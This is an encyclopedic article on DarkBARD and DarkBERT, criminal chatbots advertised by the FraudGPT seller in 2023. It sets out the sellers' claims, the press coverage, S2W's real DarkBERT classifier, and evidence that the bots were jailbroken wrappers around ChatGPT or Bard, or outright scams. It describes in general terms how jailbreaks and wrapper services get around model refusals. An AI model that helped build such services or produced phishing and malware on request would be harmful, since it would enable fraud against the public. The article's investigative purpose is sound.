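# DarkBARD and DarkBERT, the criminal chatbots advertised by the FraudGPT seller in 2023

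## The adverts of July 2023 and SlashNext's report of a new generation of bots

DarkBARD and DarkBERT were chatbots that a fraud vendor offered to other criminals in the last week of July 2023. The vendor, who used the name CanadianKingpin12, had started selling a similar product, FraudGPT, a few days earlier. The names referred to Bard, Google's public chatbot at the time, and to an existing research model, also called DarkBERT, which the university KAIST and the South Korean firm S2W had published that May for analysing dark-web text. On 1 August the security company SlashNext presented the two bots as the next generation of criminal AI. Two days later the vendor began deleting the adverts. Other researchers came to think that the bots were ordinary chatbots under new names, or that buyers would have received nothing.

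### Chatbots, wrappers and dark-web markets

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict words, and a chatbot uses one to talk to users. The companies behind the well-known chatbots train them to refuse requests for things like malware or scam letters. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model answer such requests anyway. Sancho and Ciancaglini report in *Hype vs. Reality*, a survey of criminal AI for the security company Trend Micro, that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, keeps disabling the jailbreaks it finds, and forum users then write new ones.

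A wrapper is a service with its own name and interface that passes the user's questions to somebody else's model. To the customer it can look like a new model, and a video of a chat window usually won't show the difference. A wrapper can still be useful to a criminal. Sancho and Ciancaglini expected sellers to offer access to ChatGPT with the jailbreak already in place, possibly with an anonymous account included, so that customers never have to deal with OpenAI under their own names. The term "criminal chatbot" covers any chatbot that people sell or share for fraud, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) or malware writing, whatever model it uses.

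The dark web consists of sites that people can reach only through anonymising software such as Tor. Its markets work a bit like ordinary online marketplaces, with many vendors on one site, customer reviews, and an escrow service that holds the payment until the goods arrive. The people who run a market sometimes disappear with everyone's money, which is known as an "exit scam". Netenrich, the security company whose report *FraudGPT* first brought that bot to wide notice, believed this was why CanadianKingpin12 had opened a channel on the messaging app Telegram on 23 June 2023. A channel's owner posts straight to subscribers, without a forum moderator who could take the adverts down, but also without a market's record of sales.

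### The seller and the 3,000 sales

Outpost24's *Dark AI tools* gives the fullest profile of CanadianKingpin12. The security company's analysts connected the name to an older alias and found a post in which the seller announced their return from a "vacation" and claimed to have been a top-ranking vendor since 2019 on markets including AlphaBay and Torrez. The seller also offered carding (the use of stolen payment cards) and money laundering on Telegram. Because the posts often used the word "myself", Outpost24 inferred that one person was probably behind the name. None of the activity that the company lists from before July 2023 involved building AI.

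The seller denied having built any of the bots. "I am not involved in the creation or development of this bot," they wrote in the post offering access to the tools, adding that their role was to connect buyers to the source. Sancho and Ciancaglini also recorded the seller's claim to be only a reseller. Much of the press nevertheless described the seller as a developer. Tech Newsday (2023), for example, called them FraudGPT's "enigmatic creator". This was partly excusable, because the seller was privately telling SlashNext that they were developing new bots. The seller had a motive for both statements, since a disclaimer keeps some distance from the police and angry customers, while a claim to be the developer impresses buyers. Neither statement is therefore good evidence of who made the bots, if anyone did.

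Something similar happened to the number that most often accompanied FraudGPT in the news. In the post that Outpost24 quotes, the seller boasts of "over 3,000+ confirmed sales and 1,000+ confirmed positive reviews". This is a record of everything they had sold since 2019, across half a dozen markets. Netenrich then listed "3,000+ confirmed sales/reviews" among the features of FraudGPT, directly below round-the-clock escrow, which is also a fact about the vendor's terms and not about a chatbot. From there the number moved onto the product:

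- The Hacker News (2023) reported it in the same sentence as the tool's supposed ability to write malicious code.
- Paganini (2023), in *FraudGPT, a new malicious generative AI tool appears in the threat landscape*, attributed the claim to FraudGPT's "author".
- Tech Newsday wrote that the model itself had more than 3,000 confirmed sales.
- vpnMentor took the figure as a sign of "rapid adoption" in the criminal underworld.

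The seller may have encouraged the mistake, since Sancho and Ciancaglini found Telegram posts claiming more than 3,000 "successful users" for the AI services. But the dates alone make it very hard to believe that FraudGPT itself had made 3,000 sales. Its adverts were three days old when Netenrich published on the Tuesday, so it would have needed about a thousand sales a day. At $90 each, the lowest monthly price on record for FraudGPT, those sales would have brought in $270,000.

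### Dates and prices

The adverts lasted less than two weeks.

- **22 July 2023.** The first adverts appear on Telegram and on a carding forum. Outpost24 and Netenrich both date FraudGPT to this day, though Sancho and Ciancaglini note that the first Telegram posts listed only abilities and a price, with no product name.
- **25 July.** Netenrich's report comes out, a date that Gately (2023), in *Netenrich Tracks Emergence of FraudGPT AI Bot that Accelerates Cyberattacks*, confirms. Some later accounts give this as the launch date of FraudGPT itself. On the same day somebody opens a Telegram channel to promote DarkBERT.
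- **26 July.** CanadianKingpin12 announces the sale of access to DarkBARD and DarkBERT, according to Outpost24.
- **27 July.** Sancho and Ciancaglini see FraudGPT, DarkBARD and DarkBERT on offer by name.
- **1 August.** SlashNext publishes its report.
- **3 August.** The seller starts to remove every trace of the AI tools. The Telegram announcements go, the forum posts are blank after editing, and the demonstration videos vanish from YouTube. The account that ran the DarkBERT channel shows up as deleted.

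Outpost24 says the reason for the deletions is unknown, although its analysts note that attention from researchers can lead to a seller's real name becoming public. A year later, Sancho and Ciancaglini recalled in *Surging Hype* that a single post for all four services had disappeared after one week, which fits a run from 27 July to 3 August.

The fourth service, DarkGPT, got much less attention. Outpost24 collected the seller's prices from forums, Telegram and markets. Another security firm, DarkOwl, which indexes dark-web content, published some different prices in *How Cyber Criminals Exploit AI Large Language Models like ChatGPT* (2023).

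| Product | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Lifetime | Other prices on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FraudGPT | $90 | $200 | $500 | $700 | none listed | $200 a month, $1,000 for six months, $1,700 a year (Netenrich); $70 a year (DarkOwl) |
| DarkBARD | $100 | $250 | $600 | $800 | $1,000 | none |
| DarkBERT | $110 | $275 | $650 | $800 | $1,250 | none |
| DarkGPT | none listed | none listed | none listed | none listed | $200 | none |

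Where the sources overlap, they agree on the prices of DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT, but they disagree on FraudGPT's. DarkOwl found an advert on a carding forum that matched Netenrich's higher prices, but also found CanadianKingpin12 on another market selling twelve months of a "ChatGPT Fraud Bot" for $70. That label also appears in Netenrich's illustrations of FraudGPT, so a year of what seems to be the same bot cost $70, $700 or $1,700. Sancho and Ciancaglini could find no clear description of each service's features, which left customers to choose between DarkBARD and DarkBERT by name and a $10 difference in price.

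### What Kelley was told and shown

Daniel Kelley, who describes himself as a reformed black hat (criminal) hacker, wrote the report for SlashNext, which sold protection against phishing. According to Security Boulevard's *After WormGPT and FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBART are on the Horizon*, Kelley posed as a possible buyer and contacted CanadianKingpin12 to find out how FraudGPT compared with WormGPT, a criminal chatbot that SlashNext had reported on 13 July. The seller answered that FraudGPT was much better, then brought up two more bots, which Kelley calls DarkBART and DarkBERT in his report.

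Toulas, who covered the report for the news site BleepingComputer, quotes the seller's pitch for DarkBERT, a bot "superior to all in a category of its own" thanks to its training on dark-web material. The seller also sent Kelley a video of DarkBERT presented as a chatbot for malicious use. Between the conversation and the video, the claims came to this:

- Both bots would have live access to the internet.
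- Both would work with Google Lens, Google's image-recognition tool, so that users could send pictures along with text.
- DarkBERT would help with phishing campaigns and with social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access.
- It would help to create and spread malware, including ransomware.
- It would help to exploit weaknesses in computer systems, critical infrastructure among them.
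- It would supply information on zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws for which the software's maker has no fix yet.

The seller made these promises to someone they took for a customer. None of the accounts of the investigation describes Kelley prompting DarkBARD or DarkBERT, or seeing either bot's output outside the seller's own video. By contrast, SlashNext's researchers had tested WormGPT. Varonis' *WormGPT*, the version of SlashNext's earlier report now on the website of the security company Varonis, describes how they had the bot write an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice, and found the result persuasive.

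SlashNext's warning deserved consideration in large part because a product of this kind had worked in that test. Within three weeks the company had learned of FraudGPT and then of two more bots, from a seller who was willing to talk and had a demonstration to show. Kelley admitted that the true impact was "difficult to accurately gauge" and argued only that such tools could be expected to lower the barriers for aspiring criminals. That could happen even if DarkBERT runs on an ordinary model, because someone who can't code and writes poor English gains a good deal from any chatbot that drafts a convincing invoice email and never refuses. Kelley also expected the sellers to offer API access soon, which would let a criminal's own software send requests to the bot automatically.

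The argument from speed is weaker. Kelley wrote of a "rapid progression" from WormGPT to FraudGPT to DarkBERT in under a month, but SlashNext is on record as having tried only WormGPT. The rest of the progression is a series of adverts, and a person can write several adverts in a week without developing a new tool.

Kelley noticed that CanadianKingpin12 first claimed to be developing DarkBERT and later claimed only to have access to it. Kelley suggested that the seller might be misusing S2W's DarkBERT and passing it off as their own work. The seller could also have been a reseller who overstated their part and then backed down, or someone inventing answers during the conversation. Kelley also thought it plausible that one person was responsible for the two older bots, WormGPT and FraudGPT, since the seller seemed able to arrange the sale of both. But a reseller could do that too, and Outpost24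 found no direct link between this seller and the one behind WormGPT.

Some of the background is also hard to reconcile with the dates. According to Enterprise Security Tech's *New AI-Powered Cybercrime Tools FraudGPT and DarkBERT Raise Security Concerns* (2023), which summarises SlashNext's post, the seller tried lower-level forums first and turned to Telegram after moderators removed the threads. Outpost24 reports that FraudGPT appeared on Telegram and on a carding forum on the same day. *What Happened to WormGPT and What Are Cybercriminals Using Now?* (Baron and Wojtyla, 2024) also reports that moderators removed threads. They may well have done so, but Telegram was not a fallback, because the seller had already been running a channel there for a month.

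The more important problem is that SlashNext described DarkBARD and DarkBERT as still in development on 1 August, although the seller had been advertising access to both since 26 July, with monthly, yearly and lifetime prices. Kelley's conversation may have taken place before the adverts appeared, which would mean the report was a few days out of date when it came out. It's also possible that the seller was taking money for one thing and describing another. BigDATAwire (2023) repeated that the bots were in development, but the same article quoted Delilah Schwartz of the Israeli security firm Cybersixgill, who had already seen adverts for DarkBARD on forums and Telegram. Schwartz had also noticed "a dearth of actual reviews from users" despite plenty of advertising.

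### From the report to the headlines

The press coverage mostly kept Kelley's facts but dropped the hedges. Security Boulevard reported in its second paragraph that "the creator of WormGPT–and possibly of FraudGPT" was working on the new bots, although Kelley had offered a common origin only as a plausible guess. Kelley had predicted API access, which BigDATAwire described as a "pending release". Toulas's article changed the seller's promise of information about zero-day flaws into the ability to exploit them. *New AI Threats Emerge as FraudGPT Creator Unleashes DarkBERT and DarkBART* (Basan, 2023) contradicts its own headline in the second sentence, which describes the bots as still in development.

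The most exaggerated headline was Dark Reading's *'DarkBERT' GPT-Based Malware Trains Up on the Entire Dark Web*. The seller's video had described training only on "a vast corpus" of dark-web text, and a chatbot is not malware. The article uses the present tense to claim that the bots "represent a major leap ahead for adversarial AI", although it also calls them forthcoming and cites nobody who had used one. It also splits DarkBERT in two, with DarkBART running on S2W's DarkBERT and a second criminal tool, also named DarkBERT, using the entire dark web "as its LLM". That last phrase is meaningless, since the dark web is a body of text that could train a model.

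Dark Reading also describes DarkBART as a dark version of "the Google BART AI", but BART is a language model from Meta, and Google's chatbot was Bard. The error probably comes from the spelling in SlashNext's report, because the seller's own adverts used "DarkBARD", as transcribed by Outpost24, DarkOwl, and Sancho and Ciancaglini. Toulas and Basan both explain "DarkBART" as a dark version of Google's Bard, so the two spellings almost certainly refer to one product. They misled DarkOwl, which reported that DarkBARD was on sale for $100 a month and then, in its conclusion, described DarkBART as another bot with which the seller was tempting users.

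Claims about the bots persisted after the adverts were gone. In October 2023, two months after the seller had wiped the posts, IT Brew (2023) still described DarkBERT as "circulating on cybercrime forums". *DarkBard* (2025), by Barracuda, another security company, presents the bot's abilities as real and calls it "a Swiss Army knife for cybercriminals". Cybersixgill had found the Swiss Army knife comparison two years earlier in the adverts for FraudGPT and DarkBARD.

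## Whether S2W's DarkBERT or Google Bard could have powered the bots

The seller's pitch for the advertised DarkBERT relied on its training on dark-web text. This sounded believable partly because S2W already had a model with that name and training, and it had recently become famous. S2W reported hundreds of posts about its model on Twitter and LinkedIn within a week. Some people mistook the model for a chatbot. Tom's Hardware compared it to ChatGPT in the headline *Dark Web ChatGPT Unleashed*, and S2W itself offered demo videos comparing DarkBERT with ChatGPT and Bard. Kass was more careful in *Cybercrime Fighter?*, pointing out that the model was not meant for back-and-forth chat. S2W's DarkBERT is a tool for analysing text, and it can't do most of what the seller promised.

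### How KAIST and S2W made the model

Jin, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *DarkBERT*, describe the whole process. They ran a program that followed links from one dark-web site to the next and saved the text of each page, without images or other media. They kept only pages in English, about 6.1 million of them. Many of these were useless for training, so the researchers removed:

- pages with fewer than 500 or more than 10,000 characters, which were mostly error messages, login screens and long lists of keywords;
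- duplicates;
- a random share of the pages in over-represented categories, above all pornography, which made up 41.7% of the collection.

About 1.7 million pages remained, or 5.83 GB of text. The researchers replaced email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses and the most common types of cryptocurrency address with placeholders. They also replaced any string of 38 or more characters, because they didn't want the model to learn things like executable code. These replacements reduced the text to 5.20 GB.

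The researchers collected about 801,000 pages on hacking, the topic a criminal buyer would presumably want most, but only about 57,000 made it into the training data, where they account for roughly 4% of the text. Three quarters of the hacking material was duplicate text, and the category shrank more than any other. S2W's DarkBERT was therefore trained mostly on pages about drugs, pornography, payment cards, cryptocurrency, violence and electronics.

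Jin and colleagues took RoBERTa-base, a model already trained on ordinary English text, and continued its training on the dark-web pages for about 15 days. They used four A100 graphics processors, although S2W's *AI Language Model Specialized in Darkweb (DarkBERT)* (2023) gives the number as eight. They trained one version on the raw text and one on the text with placeholders, and planned to release only the second.

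### Filling in a word and writing a reply

RoBERTa and S2W's DarkBERT are masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words. One round of training goes roughly like this:

1. The training program takes a passage and hides a few of its words.
2. The model processes the rest of the passage, on both sides of each gap, and gives every entry in its vocabulary a probability of being the missing word.
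3. The program compares these probabilities with the real word and adjusts the model so that the real word would score higher next time.

S2W's *AI Language Model Specialized in Cybersecurity (CyBERTuned)* (2024) gives the example "The capital of France is Paris." When "Paris" is hidden, the model can predict it well only if it has learned something about France and capitals. After many rounds of such predictions, it has a fairly good statistical picture of how words go together in the kind of text it was trained on.

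The models behind chatbots learn to predict the next word from only the words before it, whereas a masked model predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. Next-word prediction is easy to turn into writing because a program can pick a likely next word, add it to the text and run the model again until the reply is complete. Developers train the model further on example conversations so that it usually follows a question with an answer.

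Jin and colleagues tested S2W's DarkBERT on a real drug listing titled "25 X XTC 230 MG DUTCH MDMA PHILIPP PLEIN", for pills stamped with the logo of the fashion brand Philipp Plein. They hid the word "MDMA" and had the model predict the most likely replacements. Its ten suggestions included "pills", "speed", "oxy" and "champagne", which all make sense in a drug market, and some noise such as "translation" and "dot". For comparison, they used a version of BERT, the Google model RoBERTa is based on, that other researchers had trained on a Reddit forum about drugs. It suggested "singer", "sculptor", "driver" and other occupations, because on the ordinary web the word after "Dutch" is often somebody's job.

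That list of words is the model's normal output. An investigator can use it to learn the slang, but it is nothing like a phishing email. A programmer can get longer text from a masked model by putting a gap at the end of a sentence, filling it, adding another gap and so on. The results tend to be poor, since the model hasn't been trained to write this way or to follow instructions. S2W's DarkBERT also handles at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which is short for a conversation. It could not on its own have held the kind of conversation the seller's video advertised.

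Some people who tried the model seem to have expected a chatbot too. S2W hosts it on Hugging Face under the label "Fill-Mask". In a thread there titled *Can I Chat With DarkBERT*, Joelprakash04 reported being unable to chat with it and asked for help. Another user, hamirii, had received access and wondered in *darkBERT* whether the model could give detailed responses. Somebody replied with a few lines of code that send the model the sentence "The answer to the universe is", followed by a gap for it to fill.

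### What the model is good at

S2W's DarkBERT performs best at sorting text into categories. For each task, Jin and colleagues added a small classifier on top of the model and trained it on labelled examples. They did the same with BERT and with RoBERTa as it was before the dark-web training. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision (the share of flagged pages that belong in the category) with recall (the share of pages in the category that the model finds). All are for text with the placeholders in place, and the BERT column gives the better of two versions.

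| Task | BERT | RoBERTa | S2W's DarkBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting dark-web pages into ten categories | 92.75 | 93.31 | 94.29 |
| Recognising ransomware leak sites | 70.77 | 44.31 | 84.11 |
| Recognising noteworthy forum threads | 28.81 | 18.71 | 54.17 |

The dark-web training made little difference on the first task but a large one on the other two. It nearly doubled RoBERTa's score in detecting leak sites, where ransomware gangs publish files stolen from companies that won't pay. That test was small, with 105 leak-site pages and 679 others, but the others came from similar categories such as hacking, which made the task harder.

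The forum threads came from RaidForums, a large hacking forum, and its successors. Two analysts from a threat-intelligence company marked 249 of 1,873 threads as noteworthy because they offered things like confidential company data or serious malware. S2W's DarkBERT easily beat the other models but still found only 45% of these threads. A further test measured how many of a model's suggested words were related to a given drug. DarkBERT led the Reddit-trained BERT among the top ten suggestions, with 60% correct against 40%, but trailed it among the top fifty, with 42% against 52%. Jin and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to the answer key, which lacked dark-web names such as "Tesla" and "Champagne".

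These results are useful to someone who has to read a lot of dark-web pages, but they have little to do with what the seller promised. The closest match is the promise of information about zero-day flaws, because the analysts counted a thread as noteworthy if it distributed serious vulnerabilities, but the model can only flag threads that somebody has already posted. The model takes only text, so it could not have used the promised link to Google Lens.

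### S2W's own chatbot

A good counterargument is that a chatbot can contain more than one model. S2W itself sells a chatbot, DarkCHAT, which it describes as backed by DarkBERT and connected to XARVIS, its platform for investigating cybercrime. DarkCHAT is supposed to answer questions about the dark web and cryptocurrency within five minutes, where conventional tools would need a week or more. S2W's *AI 기반 사이버 범죄 인텔리전스 플랫폼* (2024), a Korean brochure for XARVIS, likewise presents DarkCHAT as built on DarkBERT and S2W's large collection of dark-web data.

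S2W doesn't say in either place which model writes DarkCHAT's replies, but it is almost certainly not DarkBERT. DarkBERT is an encoder, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. In one common design, DarkBERT would get some extra training for search, then do this for every page in a collection and for the user's question. The system would pick the pages whose numbers are closest to the question's and pass them to a second model, which would write the answer by repeatedly predicting the next word.

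To build something similar, the seller would have needed S2W's DarkBERT, a next-word model that would write scams, and a collection of dark-web pages to search. Jin and colleagues did not plan to release their collection, so the seller would have had to gather a new one. A competent programmer could probably have done all of this in 2023. But the next-word model would have written the phishing emails and the malware, and it could have done so without S2W's model, so most customers would never have noticed if the seller had left S2W's model out.

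No evidence has emerged that the seller had such a system. In the press accounts of Kelley's investigation for SlashNext, the only links between the advertised DarkBERT and S2W's model are the name, the claim of dark-web training and the seller's word. Toulas thought it unclear whether the seller had modified S2W's DarkBERT or "just obtained access to the model" and put it to malicious use. Access alone would not have been enough, because the unmodified model can't generate chat replies. Modifying it to do so would have meant adding another model or retraining DarkBERT so heavily that little of S2W's work remained.

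### Who could get the file

S2W's release terms were loose enough to make the seller's claim of access plausible. S2W had described the model as available on request as early as 23 May 2023, but in an undated comment on the Hugging Face page for *DarkBERT* (2023), one of the paper's authors said the team was still working on a consent form that would limit access to academic research. The team expected to finish it "by early July". An author later commented that readers could now request the model. If the team kept to its schedule, the seller had about three weeks to apply before the adverts appeared.

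Applicants had to give their name, their institution and a matching email address. Kelley objected, according to Security Boulevard, that an academic address costs about $3 on a dark-web forum. The criticism is fair, because an email address shows only that someone can use a university account, and criminals routinely trade in stolen accounts. S2W may have checked more than the address, and at least one person on Hugging Face complained that they couldn't get access. Still, a patient fraudster could probably have obtained the file.

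The file would not have been much use to the seller, though. The version that S2W planned to release was trained on text without working email addresses, links or long pieces of code, and Jin and colleagues could not extract sensitive information from it in their tests. A criminal with the $3 email address could therefore get a good classifier of dark-web pages. Kelley's argument makes it plausible that the seller had S2W's DarkBERT, but it is not evidence that they had built a chatbot on it. Press coverage tended to treat the two claims as the same. Dark Reading, for instance, reported that the seller's access would be "notable" without examining what the model could do.

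Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that the advertised DarkBERT probably just shared its name with S2W's, "coincidentally or otherwise". One of their reasons, that S2W didn't seem to offer the model to outsiders, was wrong. But S2W's DarkBERT was the wrong kind of model for a chatbot, which supports their conclusion. The shared name seems unlikely to be a coincidence, given how much attention the name had received two months earlier.

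No statement by S2W about the seller's use of the name has been found, though the company may have made one. S2W's *Beyond General LLMs* (2025) covers the model's design and its uses in the company's products but doesn't mention the criminal chatbot of the same name.

### What "based on Bard" could mean

To run a model on their own computers, people need its weights, the numbers set during training. S2W shared DarkBERT's weights with approved researchers, but Google never released the weights of the models behind Bard. Without them, nobody outside Google could retrain Bard or remove its refusals. For DarkBARD to be a literal "dark version" of Bard, someone would have had to steal the weights from Google, and there is no sign that anyone did.

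At most, DarkBARD could have been a wrapper that added a jailbreak to each question and sent it to Bard through a Google account. Sancho and Ciancaglini suspected this kind of arrangement, with either ChatGPT or Bard answering the questions. If DarkBARD relied on Bard, Google could have closed the accounts or blocked the jailbreak at any time, which makes the $1,000 lifetime subscription look like a bad deal.

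The advertised features suggest a link to Bard itself. The seller promised internet access and Google Lens, but ordinary Bard could already draw on Google's search results, and Google had added Lens to it on 13 July 2023, less than two weeks before the adverts. The same update let users export Python code to an online programming service, and Basan lists code export among the abilities the seller mentioned to Kelley. A bot that relayed questions to Bard might have offered some of these features, but a seller with no bot could also have copied the list from Google's announcement.

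## The case that the bots were wrappers or a fraud on buyers

If DarkBARD was a wrapper around Bard or ChatGPT, its customers got a tool that worked, at least for a while, whereas a scam would have left them with nothing. Sceptics have suggested both and haven't always distinguished them. Sancho and Ciancaglini, who made the first detailed case for wrappers, wrote that wrappers would be "a clever way to scam customers". But someone who has overpaid for a wrapper can still write phishing emails with it, so "scam" is clearer when it refers only to a sale in which the buyer receives nothing usable.

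### Four models in a week

The argument that the bots were wrappers starts from WormGPT, the one criminal chatbot that Sancho and Ciancaglini thought was probably a real custom model. Its seller announced in March 2023 that it was in development and released it in June. Sancho and Ciancaglini concluded that customising a single model takes months, even for a dedicated team. CanadianKingpin12 was offering four products at once, and somebody would have had to pay for the computing power to customise them all. Sancho and Ciancaglini found no concrete proof that any of the four worked. Even for FraudGPT, the best known, they found only promotional material and demo videos from the seller on other forums.

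They therefore thought it very unlikely that these were new models, and hypothesized that the bots redirected requests to ChatGPT or Bard, using stolen accounts, a jailbreak and a VPN (a service that hides where a connection comes from). They suspected that DarkGPT was a script that jailbreaks ChatGPT, which would fit its one-off price of $200, since a script costs the seller nothing to keep running.

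The researchers had observed four similar products in one Telegram channel within days, with vague descriptions and no independent demonstration. The claim about time and money is an inference from WormGPT's history. It is a good argument against one person having built four custom models, but it is weaker if the seller was only a reseller, as they claimed, because several developers could have started months earlier. Nobody has identified any such developers. The argument also doesn't rule out a ready-made open model that rarely refuses requests, which the seller could have downloaded and put behind a login page in a day or two. That would still be a wrapper, but neither Google nor OpenAI could have shut it down.

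Concluding that the bots were wrappers because they were not custom models is mostly guesswork. Sancho and Ciancaglini did not report logging in to any of the four bots or seeing where one sent its requests, and a lack of proof is what one would expect from a seller with no product at all.

Ciancaglini and Sancho later found that kind of evidence for a different bot, BlackhatGPT, as they describe in *Back to the Hype* (2024). Its seller presented it as a new criminal model and published demo videos, one of which showed the bot's web address. The researchers connected to that address and found an interface that sent a jailbreak prompt to OpenAI's API. The DarkBERT video might have contained a similar clue, but there is no record of anyone checking, and DarkBERT's seller soon took the YouTube videos down.

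### Trend Micro's move towards the scam view

By May 2024 the Trend Micro researchers Ciancaglini and Sancho were using the term "jailbreak-as-a-service" for anonymous wrappers whose sellers kept the jailbreak up to date. According to SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024), which covered their talk at the RSA security conference, they put FraudGPT, DarkBARD, DarkBERT and DarkGPT in a separate category of potential scams, whose sellers listed abilities without any demo or other evidence. They added that such offers "could also be botched projects".

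The criterion doesn't fit these bots very well. The same researchers had mentioned the seller's demo videos for FraudGPT in 2023, and Kelley had received one for DarkBERT. A seller's video is weak evidence, but BlackhatGPT also had demo videos, and it did exist as a wrapper.

A few weeks after the talk, Sancho and Ciancaglini wrote that the very similar bots sold alongside DarkBERT and the quick removal of the advert had suggested it "was just a scam". They had known about both in August 2023, when they favoured the wrapper hypothesis, and they cited no new evidence about DarkBERT to explain why their judgement had changed.

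Sancho and Ciancaglini reported that DarkBERT and WormGPT were on sale again, now as apps with an optional "Siri kit". They assumed that this meant voice control and noted that Apple had just announced something similar for the iPhone. If the kit was real, they wrote, criminals had for once released a new feature before the big companies did. They don't describe trying either app. They couldn't tell whether the new versions of WormGPT continued the old project or only reused a famous name. The same doubt applies to the new DarkBERT, and it is unclear whether CanadianKingpin12 was selling it.

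### Researchers' attempts to buy the bots

In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing the advertised DarkBERT. The team, from Indiana University Bloomington, collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. They searched for 145 keywords related to language models, filtered the results with GPT-4 and checked them by hand. This left 25 listings for 14 criminal AI services.

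The researchers then tried to get hold of the services. They always asked the seller for a free trial copy first and paid only if they didn't get one. They obtained nine samples, two free and seven bought. The five services they couldn't obtain were DarkBERT, DarkBARD, FraudGPT, WormGPT and BlackhatGPT.

When Lin and colleagues asked the DarkBERT vendor about the bot's capabilities and performance, the vendor became alarmed and refused to sell. The researchers give this as an example of sellers suspecting them of being "white hat", meaning security researchers. They paid for FraudGPT, whose website was supposed to email access automatically after confirming a cryptocurrency payment, but they never received access. They don't separately describe an attempt to buy DarkBARD.

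The refusal is weak evidence of either a fraud or a wrapper. A seller with nothing to deliver might avoid detailed questions, but could also take the money. A seller with a working wrapper had a good reason to turn researchers away, because they might identify the model behind it and report the accounts. Lin and colleagues don't name the DarkBERT vendor, so the seller who refused may not have been CanadianKingpin12. Because they never had a sample, their tests of what criminal chatbots can write don't cover DarkBERT or DarkBARD.

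The team's failure to receive FraudGPT after paying for it looks much more like fraud, but it doesn't prove that the product never existed. The team also paid for WormGPT and BlackhatGPT without receiving them, yet SlashNext's researchers had used WormGPT in July, and BlackhatGPT turned out to be a wrapper that sent prompts to OpenAI. The money may have gone to an imitator, or to a seller who had stopped providing the service but left the payment page up.

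Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, made a more direct test of the named seller. As Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes it, the researchers contacted CanadianKingpin12 on Telegram to get access to FraudGPT. After long negotiations:

1. The seller gave them a username and password for FraudGPT's dark-web site.
2. The login didn't work.
3. The seller asked for cryptocurrency to buy a "crack", a piece of software that would supposedly get them past the login page.

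Somebody who ran the site could have reset the password. Even an honest reseller selling access to the service would have had little reason to charge a customer for breaking into it. Cisco Talos concluded that CanadianKingpin12 had no working product and was taking customers' cryptocurrency, and several other victims reported the same thing.

This is the best evidence for the scam view. It concerns FraudGPT, but the seller had advertised DarkBERT and DarkBARD alongside it as similar products, and there is no obvious reason the seller would have had working versions of only those two. It is not certain, though, that the person in the chat was the real seller. Outpost24 had found a Telegram account called "Canadiankingpin" that used the profile picture of WormGPT's seller, and thought it most likely belonged to a sloppy scammer. It is also possible that the seller had a wrapper in July 2023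 and kept taking money after it stopped working.

### What buyers reported

Lin and colleagues found that forum users had reported scams involving FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD. They cite a Hack Forums thread about WormGPT's closure but don't quote the complaints, so it is hard to know how many users had paid for a bot and how many were repeating a suspicion.

On the four criminal forums studied in Sophos' *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, users accused both FraudGPT and WormGPT of being scams, and one warned others about paying for "basic gpt jailbreaks". That warning is a complaint about wrappers, from someone who thought the product might work but wasn't worth the price. WormGPT worked for some people and was still called a scam, particularly after it closed and licences stopped working. Sophos found ten criminal or security-themed chatbots on these forums, but neither DarkBERT nor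 DarkBARD was among them.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of forum posts up to December 2025, found no significant evidence of users describing success with "Dark AI" tools in general. Criminals with a good tool may keep quiet about it, but forum users also gain status by showing off what works.

Lin and colleagues obtained a working bot called DarkGPT, but it was probably not the DarkGPT that CanadianKingpin12 advertised as a fourth product. Theirs cost $0.78 for 50 messages, while CanadianKingpin12 wanted $200 for lifetime access. Sophos also describes DarkGPT as the project of a Hack Forums user. If the two products were different, the working sample is no evidence that CanadianKingpin12 ever delivered anything.

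### Listings that outlived the deletions

The prices and dates in the Indiana study don't match the July adverts. Lin and colleagues list DarkBERT at $90 a month and DarkBARD at $80, each $20 below the seller's July price, and date both to August. They also report that 24 of their 25 listings, all except FraudGPT's, were still active when they stopped checking in March 2024, but CanadianKingpin12 had begun deleting the adverts on 3 August 2023.

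The two research teams looked in different places, which is part of the explanation. Outpost24 saw the deletions on Telegram, YouTube and forums, while Lin and colleagues cite a one-month DarkBERT offer on Abacus Market and a six-month DarkBARD offer on Kingdom Market. They also cite a promotional page for each bot on Telegraph, a publishing service that puts the date in a page's address. Both addresses contain "08-13", so somebody was promoting the bots again ten days after the deletions began.

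The vendor selling the bots on Abacus and Kingdom may well have been CanadianKingpin12. A single vendor posted 11 of the 25 listings, all on those two markets, and DarkBERT and DarkBARD are the only services for which Lin and colleagues cite a page on either one. The vendor therefore probably sold both bots, with a separate listing for each subscription length. CanadianKingpin12 had boasted of past sales on Kingdom, and both bots were discounted by $20, which suggests that someone was working from the original price list. The seller could have removed the advertisements from the places where journalists were looking and kept selling on the markets at lower prices.

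But a copycat could have used the same price list. Kaspersky's *WormGPT mimicking phishing scams surface on the darknet* (2023) describes websites that offered criminals fake access to WormGPT. The sites differed in design, prices and payment methods, and some advertised a trial version but gave access only after payment. The name DarkBERT was easy to exploit in the same way because it was famous and its original adverts were gone.

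The claim that the listings survived until March 2024 can't be true of the DarkBARD offer on Kingdom Market, which German police shut down in December 2023. The DarkBERT listing on Abacus could have lasted that long. If it did, the app that Sancho and Ciancaglini noticed in mid-2024 was less of a comeback than they thought, because they had based their earlier report that the bots were gone on the seller's Telegram channel.

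### The view that the seller had real access

Outpost24 took the products more seriously. Its analysts wrote that the new criminal AI tools had shown "remarkable profitability". They gave CanadianKingpin12 as an example of someone who gets access to a closed model (one whose owner controls who can use it) and resells that access to other criminals. They don't identify the model. If they meant ChatGPT or Bard, they were describing the wrapper hypothesis. If they meant S2W's DarkBERT, the resold access could not have provided a chatbot.

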